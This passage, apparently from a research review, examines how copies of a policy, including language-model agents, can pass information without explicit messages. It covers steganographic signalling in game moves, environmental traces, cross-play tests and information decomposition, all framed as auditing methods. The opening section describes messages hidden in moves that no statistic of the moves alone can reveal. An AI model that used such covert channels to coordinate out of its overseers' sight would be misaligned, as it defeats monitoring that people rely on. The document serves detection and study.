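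The method also sent black-and-white images through video games without losing any pixels. The images were 16×16 pixels in Cartpole, where the player balances a pole, and 22×22 in Pong. The sender still achieved the highest possible score in both games. When 5% of the Pong player's actions were replaced at random, it still transmitted the image perfectly but won only about 80% of its games.

This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only a record of moves. The moves have the same overall frequencies with and without hidden messages, so no statistic of the moves alone can reveal them. An auditor who can change the sender's private input and rerun the game would see different moves. But Sokota and colleagues designed this code and gave it to both agents. Their results show how much information good play can carry, but they don't show that trained teams usually use such a code.

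Sokota's receiver sees every action. In most games, teammates see only the results, which may be less informative. If a player next to a wall can either stand still or push against it, a teammate who sees only positions can't tell which it did. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, derived the most information that actions can reliably carry to such an observer:

C = max I(X; S⁺ | S)

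Here S is the current state, X is the action and S⁺ is the next state. The maximum is over all policies that choose actions at random based on the current state. C is at least 1 bit per step if two moves always lead to different positions, but the choice between moves that always lead to the same position conveys no information.

Wu and colleagues find that signaling through actions usually lowers the reward, whereas Sokota's agents kept theirs. The difference depends on how many equally good moves the agents have. They can signal by choosing among those moves without losing reward, but to signal more they have to pick worse ones. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason why teams that signal through actions often do worse than teams with messages.

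A large capacity also doesn't mean that an agent has anything private to convey.

### Traces left in the environment

An action that leaves a mark can also inform a teammate long afterward. Biologists call coordination through such marks stigmergy. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) describes the marks as a memory, spread through the environment, that links one individual's actions to what others do later and elsewhere.

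Agents in recent simulations use traces in similar ways. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), agents leave traces about food, hazards, encounters and places they have explored, and combine what they read with their own memories. *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026) puts trained agents among simulated ants. The trained agents influence the ants only by changing the scent around them, which the ants respond to as they ordinarily would.

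A second copy can learn where its teammate has been from a hole the teammate dug, but only if it doesn't already know. It learns nothing new about this if it watched the digging, unless it has no memory of earlier steps. The hole can be informative if fog hid the digging. A hole also changes where players can walk, so an agent may avoid it without learning who dug it or why.

Some artificial traces are message channels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes earlier work in which agents coordinate through a digital pheromone map, a grid of values that agents can write to and read. If the map affects the game only through the agents that read it, then writing to it is sending a message, even if indirectly, that teammates can read later.

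The boundary between ordinary actions and signals is less clear with language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts shared documents, code repositories and task queues as stigmergy, and contrasts them with explicit messages. Code that one agent commits may be part of the finished product and also show the next agent what remains to be done. A comment in the code that reads "don't change this function yet" doesn't affect how the program runs, so it is effectively a message.

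An auditor can test a trace the same way as a message, by replacing it. For a physical trace such as a hole, it is better to change only what the next agent sees and leave the ground as it was. Otherwise, the agent might take a different path only because the old one is no longer passable.

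## Checking how much of the agreement was fixed in training

In Hanabi, a hint about red works as a signal to play the newest card only if both players have learned that meaning. Copies always agree on the meaning because they run the same policy. An auditor can find out how much a team depends on this prior agreement by pairing its members with players that never trained with them.

### The cross-play test

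Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call this test cross-play. The auditor trains several teams separately with the same method, mixes their members, and compares the mixed teams' scores with those of the original teams, known as self-play scores. For two-player teams A and B, the cross-play score is

½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the average return and A₁ is team A's player in the first seat. With more than two teams, the auditor averages over all pairs.

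Suppose the ball is at 5 and the players are at 4 and 6. Copies from run A have learned that player 1 fetches the ball, and copies from run B have learned that player 2 does. A team from a single run gets the ball every time. If player 1 comes from A and player 2 from B, both run for it. If player 1 comes from B and player 2 from A, both make room and nobody fetches it.

The test can be expensive because it needs at least one more training run. OpenAI had two full runs, OpenAI Five and Rerun, and played them against each other. A cross-play test would instead put heroes controlled by policies from both runs on the same team.

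### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers at the same time. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Copies trained together settle on one of the 1-point levers, say the third, and earn 1 every time. Another training run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine. The probability that players from two separate runs have the same lever is

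9 × (1/9)² = 1/9

so they earn about 0.11 on average. A player trained to suit a large population of such teams can't do any better, because whichever lever it chooses, at most a ninth of its partners choose the same one.

The players could do much better by respecting the game's symmetry, which means not favouring any lever over others just like it. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, but there is only one 0.9 lever. Two players who both reason this way choose the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9, even if they have never met. Ordinary self-play never finds this solution because 0.9 is less than 1, and copies that only ever play with each other have no reason to use it.

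### What a drop in the score can mean

A drop from self-play to cross-play shows that the players relied on something that differs between training runs, but not that they sent signals during play. In the lever game, the score falls from 1 to 0.11 even though both players choose at once and neither has private information.

The cause may be something other than a convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists two alternatives. Some training runs may have produced poor players, or the players may be brittle, so that a new partner with slightly different timing leads them into states they never saw in training, where they fail.

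Gessler and colleagues show the second problem in a game that needs no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights a bulb whose number is even for one animal and odd for the other, so Bob can always work out the animal from the bulb. Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

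The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret. Players that act at random score equally badly with every partner, so a small gap means little unless both scores are high.

### Other-Play and its successors

The goal of zero-shot coordination is to find a training method whose agents can coordinate with partners they have never met. The method of Hu and colleagues, Other-Play, keeps the players from agreeing on arbitrary labels by maximising

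E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, a policy that chooses the third lever now meets a partner whose choice is equally likely to be any of the nine, so it earns 1/9. A policy that chooses the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9, because no relabelling can turn that lever into another. Training therefore leads to the 0.9 lever, and in the experiment separate runs all coordinated on it.

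In Hanabi, φ shuffles the five colours in one of 120 ways, so red can't come to mean something that blue doesn't. The table compares average two-player scores out of 25. SAD is a training method for Hanabi, and the additional task is to predict whether a card is playable. The last two rows come from later work, described below.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
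| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the additional task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Independent PPO, low entropy bonus | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, higher entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The first row shows that players can score well together without the score revealing how much they rely on prior agreement. One SAD player used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call such arbitrary conventions "handshakes". The players in the first four rows came from networks of different designs, so not all of the drop is due to chance differences between runs.

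Other-Play also improved play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But Other-Play doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. One agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled.

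Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that this is a flaw in the method itself. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers, twice. They earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. With no way to agree beforehand, both choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either rule earns 0.5 on average, and Other-Play rates them equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5.

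Like Boutilier's agents, which toss coins until they match, these players start without a convention and can beat chance only by reacting to each other's random choices. Players who start with less agreement may therefore communicate more during play.

Building the symmetry into the network has brought only a small gain so far. In *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) averaged a network's outputs over relabelled versions of its input. The cross-play score in Hanabi rose from 15.32 to 16.08, a difference within the margin of error.

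A much simpler change worked better. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. Cross-play rose from 15.45 to 24.45 in two-player Hanabi, above the previous best of 24.30, and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four players.

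They also proved that with a large enough bonus, training ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers an idealised case with exact updates and a separate table entry for every history. Neural networks trained on samples don't meet these conditions, so the Hanabi result is better evidence that the method works in practice.

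It doesn't work everywhere, however. In the lever game, a very large bonus makes the partner choose almost at random, so each lever matches about a tenth of the time. A 1-point lever then earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever only 0.09, so the agent comes to prefer the nine 1-point levers equally. This preference is symmetric, but the agent earns just 1/9 on average if it picks among them at random. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in the memory game Yokai, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned anything.

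The Hanabi players with the higher bonus scored almost as well after changing partners, because separate runs had arrived at compatible ways of informing each other. They must have been informing each other, since nobody in Hanabi can see their own cards. In the lever game, players from separate runs fail even though neither has anything to tell the other. We therefore can't tell from a cross-play score, high or low, whether a team communicates.

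### Overcooked

Overcooked is a useful test for teams with a shared observation, because both players see the whole kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents in self-play, then paired them with people and with a network that imitated people. The agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the network.

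In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks must move around a central counter. For each part of the task, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go in the same direction. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. In a study with 60 people, agents trained with a model of human play scored higher than self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two.

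Carroll and colleagues considered unfamiliar states as another explanation for their results, but thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues later tested this explanation by training ten self-play agents for each kitchen, then another ten that started their training games from states collected in games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added states | Cross-play with added states |
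|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring it only fell from 118 to 71, and the choice between clockwise and anticlockwise could account for much of the remaining gap. The agents were also not completely isolated from each other, since all ten practised from the collected states. If those states mostly showed cooks moving clockwise, they could have nudged the agents towards the same convention.

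Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, looked for conventions directly. They took agents that had trained separately in many different kitchens and put them in the same situation in Coordination Ring, holding an onion in the bottom left corner. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

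Training in varied environments helps agents play with partners they haven't trained with. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play across many kitchens produced agents that could cooperate with new partners and with people. But in a simpler game, where two agents had to reach the same goal out of two, Zhang and colleagues found that such agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. This game is much like choosing between two equal levers, so knowing more states doesn't help an agent predict which goal its partner will pick.

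Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Strouse (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a population of self-play agents and saved versions from earlier in their training. When paired with new agents and with people, it scored significantly higher than self-play agents did. Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens, and their agent did better with 73 human participants than agents trained by five earlier methods. Varied partners expose an agent to both more conventions and more states, so neither result shows which of the two made the difference.

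In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' revised version of the game, the players no longer see everything. In one kitchen, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and that cook can give up points to press a button that reveals it to the other. Self-play teams avoided losing points by using arbitrary signs instead, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others. The added starting states raised the score with others only to −17, while Other-Play reached 4.

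Scores fall in both versions of Overcooked, but one cook has a recipe to pass on only in the revised game. The evidence that the cooks pass it on comes from the rules about who sees the recipe and from what they do with the ingredients. The fall in score shows that strangers don't understand the signs.

### Is shared training itself communication?

If copies agree because they trained together, one could argue that they communicated during training. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, describe how information could pass. When n agents share a policy, the algorithm works out a change to the parameters from each agent's experience, called a gradient, and applies the average:

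g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Suppose agent 1 earns a reward by fetching a ball on the left. Its gradient g₁ makes that move more likely, and agent 2 plays the next game with the changed parameters. Agent 1's experience has changed agent 2's behavior, although Vadori and colleagues write that their framework has no explicit communication among agents.

Cope and Schoots strengthen the argument by distinguishing a protocol that agents set up during a game from one they already have when it begins. In their game, a teacher first labels objects that both players can see, then uses a label to name an object that only the teacher sees. Agents trained together usually skip the first step because their parameters already store the labels. Everyone would call the labelling communication if it happened during the game, so it may seem arbitrary to exclude it just because it happened earlier, in training.

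The opposing view is that training is prior agreement. Two friends going to a fair agree to meet at the fountain if they lose each other. They communicate when they make the plan. When they lose each other and both walk to the fountain, nothing passes between them, and neither can learn from the plan what the other has seen since making it.

A trained policy is like this plan. Its parameters may contain the rule "stay put if you see an opponent, and kick left if your teammate stays put", but they can't contain whether there is an opponent at 9 in today's game. Under the definition based on private information, the parameters are part of what agent 2 has without agent 1's help. Changing what agent 1 sees today doesn't change them.

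A copy can also learn facts in training that hold in every game, and acting on them may look like having inside information. If the hidden opponent always stood at 9 in training, a copy might kick left even when neither it nor its teammate had seen anyone. If the copy still kicked left in a game where the opponent stood somewhere else, that would show it was following a habit.

The two sides can agree about what happened and still disagree about which period matters. Training is the relevant period for studying where a convention came from. The second view is better for judging whether copies need to pass anything during play. If shared training counted as communication, every team of copies would communicate, and an auditor could no longer distinguish a version of OpenAI Five with a pool from one without.

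The first view also fits copies less well than it seems to, because a shared policy is a single learner that gets experience from several positions. The view fits agents with separate networks that train together better, such as the pursuers studied by Grupen and colleagues, because each agent is a separate learner that changes in response to what the others do.

On the first view, players from separate runs didn't communicate in training, since they shared no experience or gradients. Yet Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi players coordinated almost perfectly with partners from other runs. Policies can therefore agree closely without information passing between them, even in training.

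Such players still have some prior agreement, because their designers used the same code and settings. Treutlein and colleagues think even this is too much for a fair test of zero-shot coordination. Designers who share code could include a fixed random rule for choosing between equally good conventions, which would be another form of prior agreement. They suggest that designers should share only general ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. Copies of one policy are at the other extreme, since they share every parameter.

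If training counts as prior agreement, we can test copies, separate networks that trained together, and players from separate runs in the same way, by changing one player's private information.

This view requires training to have ended before play begins. Suppose a team keeps learning after deployment, and one copy discovers a weakness in an opponent on Monday. An overnight update could change how all the copies play against that opponent on Tuesday. One copy's private information would then have reached its teammates through the parameters. An auditor should therefore check that the parameters did not change during the period in question.

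## Applying the tests to copies of a language model

Language-model agents often work in teams of copies too, because a developer can start several conversations with one model. The policy here maps the text a copy has received so far to probabilities over what it writes next. The shared observation is the text all the copies receive, usually most of the prompt. Private information is anything in one copy's prompt, notes or earlier answers that a teammate lacks.

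The copies in OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by playing it together, so training could settle who does what. A language model gets its behaviour from general training, which usually doesn't include playing the game at hand with copies of itself. The software also samples each answer, so copies may respond differently to the same prompt. If a model answers "red" with probability 0.9 and "blue" with probability 0.1, two copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

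### Focal points

People can often coordinate without an agreed convention. Suppose two strangers win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people tend to name 1, 50 or 100, so they match more often. The economist Thomas Schelling called options that stand out to everyone focal points.

Language models also use focal points. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) prints the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a game where two hospitals have to choose the same option without talking. The model chose "Alpha". The reasons it gave were that Alpha comes first in the alphabet and in the description, and that the other side was probably reasoning the same way.

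This kind of agreement depends on names and order, which have no effect on the payoffs. An auditor should therefore check whether the copies received the same wording in the same order.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions. The human answers came from earlier experiments in which about 50 people in Amsterdam answered 14 of the questions and 50 in Nottingham answered the other 14. Each model answered every question 30 times in each of three random orders, for 90 runs per question.

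The questions came with three different instructions. Under "pick", the player chooses an option. Under "guess", the player tries to name what a partner chose. Under "coordinate", both players score only if they choose the same option.

The coordination index (CI) is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If n players choose among m options, and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

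CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six choose A, three choose B and one chooses C. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 2. Random choice gives 1 on average, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

The table shows the average normalised index for people and for two families of models. The Llama column combines three models, and the Qwen column combines two.

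| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions under both "guess" and "coordinate". Models from a single family agreed more because their answers varied less. A family isn't quite a team of copies, though, since the Llama figures combine three versions.

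The random orders also lead to an underestimate of how well copies with identical prompts would coordinate. Suppose a model always chooses the first of five options, and the three orders each put a different option first. Two copies with the same prompt would always agree, so the normalised index for any one order would be 5. Over all 90 runs, 30 per order, the index is 5 × (3 × 30 × 29) / (90 × 89) ≈ 1.63.

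More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B. With more effort, it wrote longer justifications but often chose the first option in a shuffled list. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly chose 2000 in the "guess" condition. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, the model at high effort often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

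### Coordination or mere similarity?

The models' biggest advantage over people is under "pick", where nothing rewards agreement. Calling this coordination would be misleading, because two copies that both favor blue will both say "blue" whether or not they have a reason to match.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated similarity from coordination by changing only the incentive. They gave 16 models and 301 people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

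| Players | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Models with copies of themselves, average | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Models with other models, average | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-70B with copies | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with copies | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B with copies | 92% | 92% | 93% |

On average, copies agreed 58% of the time without trying to match, and rewarding them for matching added only 14 percentage points. The models still responded to the reward, naming the number 1 in 78.8% of answers when they had to match, compared with 5.8% when they had no incentive.

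Gemma 3 27B would look like an excellent coordinator in a test that only rewarded matching. But it agreed with itself just as often when it was supposed to differ, so its high score reflects similarity between the copies, not coordination. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself less often when it was trying to than when it wasn't. Aharon and colleagues found a similar reversal on a question about prizes, where the models' normalised index fell from 2.80 under "pick" to 2.71 under "coordinate". People's index rose from 1.46 to 4.33, mostly because they chose "win money".

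An auditor should therefore ask the same question with no incentive, with a reward for matching and with a reward for differing. Agreement between different models is also useful because it serves as a cross-play score. Here it was 53% when models had to match, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on shared parameters.

In these experiments, neither similar answers nor coordinated ones count as communication, because each answer comes from a separate query and no copy receives anything that depends on another's answer. The prompt and the shared parameters are common causes of the answers.

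### When the copies have to differ

Copies of a language model, like copies of any policy, need a label or private randomness to take different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models only that the other players were running the same model. The copies played once, with no messages or history. A score of 0 means they earned as much as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The best possible outcome scores 1 and the worst −1.

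Many models did well when copies had to match. When they had to differ, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, because both copies kept choosing the same action. With four to six players and three actions each, nearly all the models tested fell below 0 in most kinds of game. (The two strongest models did not play these games because of the cost.)

Yet one of those two, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored at least 0.86 in two-player games that rewarded different actions. If every mismatch earns the same reward, copies with identical inputs can't average above 0, because their best strategy is to randomise evenly, and that is the equilibrium that scores 0. Something must therefore have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but they also describe querying them "as Players 1 and 2". If those names were in the prompts, they were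 labels, and Luna may have used them better.

Giving copies different labels is not enough to coordinate them if the policy has no rule for using the labels. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies collect eight balls within ten steps. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With identical prompts and no randomness in their answers, the copies never finished. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because both still went for the same ball and changed their choices in the same way after each collision. Training a team can attach a meaning to each label, but these copies had to come up with one themselves.

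Asking each copy to predict its teammate's choice helped somewhat. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the copies had to choose the same ball, but about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked each copy to work out whether a target needed one agent or both, divide the work for the whole team, and take the part that matched its own role. This raised the success rate across all their versions of the task from 71.1% to 99.6%.

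This is close to the central-controller argument. The method worked about as well when the copies weren't told what their teammates had done, which suggests they relied more on the plan than on watching each other. But they could still see which balls remained, which gave them some information about past moves.

### Copies that expect to understand each other

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested copies in a game where one player does have something to tell the other. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the score, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which loses the team 5 points. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point. If Bob guesses the animal, the team gains 10 points when he is right and loses 10 when he is wrong. If he declines to guess, it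 gains 0.5 points.

The light is a message channel, since it has no other effect on the game. If "on" means "cat" to both players, they earn 10 points every time, and the opposite convention works equally well. Players who share no convention should remove the wall and earn 10 − 5 = 5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for "cat" and coordinated well with itself. Its copies were communicating, because changing the animal that Alice saw would change Bob's guess. GPT-5.2, as Alice, initially removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the prompt said that the other player was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. If both animals are equally likely, guessing earns zero on average, so the copies gave up a guaranteed 5 points by leaving the wall in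 place.

Identical parameters don't guarantee that the two halves of a convention fit together. The model receives one prompt as Alice and another as Bob, and its general training may not have made its answers to the two consistent. Self-play on this game would reward only pairs of answers that match.

In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, telling models that they faced a copy made little difference on average. The effect probably depends on what the model gives up by trusting its partner. In the light game, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but it made some smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention.

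### A group that hears only "too high" or "too low"

In most of these games, each copy acts once. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups that can adjust over many rounds. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The copies aren't told how many teammates they have or what the others guessed. After each round, every copy receives the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

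Copies that all guess the same number usually fail in this game. If the target is 53 and all ten copies guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all move to 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and they can go back and forth forever. To reach 53 they need to make different guesses, for example seven copies guessing 5 and three guessing 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

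- In Plain, all the copies had the same instructions, which told them to search by halving the remaining range.
- Persona also gave each copy a different character, with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- In the Theory-of-Mind condition, the copies had personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and complement it.

The agents in all three conditions are copies, because a persona changes a copy's input but not its parameters. The persona works as a label, and having distinct characters seems to matter more than who they are, since which characters were in a group made no detectable difference.

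### Information decomposition

To find out how the groups worked, Riedl divided up the information that the agents' guesses give about what happens next. Some of it is redundant, meaning that either of two agents provides it. Some is unique to one agent. The rest is synergistic, meaning that it is available only from both agents together. For two agents and an outcome Y,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to 1 + unique to 2 + synergistic

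where I is mutual information, as before. Some examples with fair coins show the difference.

| What the agents show | Outcome Y | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the same coin | That coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Each shows its own coin | Agent 1's coin | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each shows its own coin | Whether the coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the last row, either coin alone says nothing about the outcome, but the two together determine it.

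Riedl used three main tests. The first measures how much synergistic information two agents' guesses contain about their next guesses. The second checks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added together. The third measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data, and also tested whether agents had consistent individual habits, such as always guessing a little high.

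Agents differed more from each other when they had personas, and they differed most in the Theory-of-Mind condition. That was also the only condition in which three agents' guesses clearly predicted the group's next error. Riedl interprets this to mean that the group's members played different parts while pursuing the same goal.

Redundancy and synergy predicted success only in combination (an interaction of 0.24, p = 0.014). In the game with a target of 53, alignment would bring all the copies close to 5, and differentiation would let a few of them go one higher. The group's total would swing between 50 and 60 if the copies only aligned, and their guesses would scatter if they only differentiated.

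This interpretation makes sense for the task, but the evidence for it is limited. The prompts changed how GPT-4.1 groups behaved but did not clearly make them more successful, since success rates were about the same in all three conditions. The estimated effect of the Theory-of-Mind prompt on success through increased synergy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The interaction is also a correlation within a single task.

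Some of the tests for synergy are fragile too. On the test that predicts the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value was tiny. In groups of the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, a similar share (3.3%) had a p-value below 0.05, but the combined p-value was 1.

The results of the pairwise test also changed with the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and removed each agent's steady trend, synergy was significant in the Plain and Persona conditions but not in Theory of Mind. When the baseline was a group of simple agents that only halve the range, only Theory of Mind passed.

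### The argument over such tests

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a group more than the sum of its parts only if they find synergistic information about the task, which would make such claims testable. They add that cloned parts can provide only redundant information, which is true if the clones behave identically. But copies of one policy can behave differently. For example, two copies that each toss a private coin produce the synergy in the last row of the table.

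The main technical objection is that nobody agrees on how to measure redundancy. Some of the properties that researchers want from a measure contradict each other. One common measure takes the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions:

redundant = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

This formula can give a positive synergy for agents that ignore each other. Suppose each of two agents tosses its own coin once and shows the same result in two successive rounds. Let Y be the pair of results in the second round. Each agent's first result gives 1 bit about Y, and together they give 2 bits. The formula counts 1 bit as redundant, although the coins are independent. That leaves no unique information, so the remaining 1 bit is counted as synergistic.

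Riedl's pairwise test has this form because it predicts two agents' next guesses from their current ones. The main version measures redundancy differently but gives the same result in this example. The comparison with shuffled data is therefore essential, but it removes the false synergy only if the shuffling preserves each agent's own habits.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of parts, outcome, timescale and redundancy measure. The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of agents that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more, which is why Riedl looked at pairs and triplets in groups of ten. The two argue that the vocabulary is useful even when nobody can compute every term, and that researchers should check their results with several measures. This is a reasonable defence of the concepts, but it doesn't make any one estimate of synergy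 reliable.

A more basic limitation for an auditor is that a decomposition can describe how agents' contributions combine, but it can't show whether one agent informed the other. Two agents that each flip a private coin can produce synergy without communicating. If one agent sends the result of its flip to another, which repeats it, they communicate but produce only redundancy about that coin.

### Is the group's feedback a channel?

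The feedback in Riedl's game is a shared observation, because every copy receives the same words. It can also carry private information from one copy to the rest. Suppose the target is 53, nine copies' guesses add up to 48, and the tenth randomly draws 4 or 6. If it draws 4, the sum is 52 and every copy reads "too low". If it draws 6, the sum is 54 and every copy reads "too high". The other nine copies' next guesses will probably depend on a draw that none of them saw.

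Under the definition based on private information, the tenth copy has communicated, even if it didn't mean to and even though the others can't tell who changed the result. If the other nine guesses had added up to 40, the feedback would have been "too low" after either draw, and the others would have learned nothing about the draw. While the game continues, the feedback has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit per round.

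Xie and colleagues would call the feedback a public stream, which can range from revealing nothing to letting the agents work out exactly what everyone did. Riedl's feedback reveals close to nothing, since it reduces 51¹⁰ possible combinations of guesses to "too high", "too low" or success.

It still isn't a message channel, because every guess also counts towards the sum that decides the game. Riedl's description of the game as "without direct agent communication" is therefore fair, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the copies can't affect one another.

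Other games without text let agents pass more information to each other. In *LoopBench* (2025), language-model agents form a ring with an odd number of places, and each repeatedly chooses one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. Each agent sees its own and its neighbours' past colours and keeps private notes. Agents with the same prompt and history can begin to act differently only if their sampled answers differ, and their neighbours can see such a difference in the colours they choose.

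An auditor can test all of these routes by editing text. Hayler and colleagues estimated a model's policy by giving it the same prompt 100 times and counting the answers. In Riedl's game, the auditor could change one copy's guess, recalculate the feedback, and query each teammate 100 times with the original prompt and 100 times with the new one. Repetition is necessary because sampling alone could change a single answer. The auditor should leave the teammates' own earlier guesses unchanged so that only the feedback differs.
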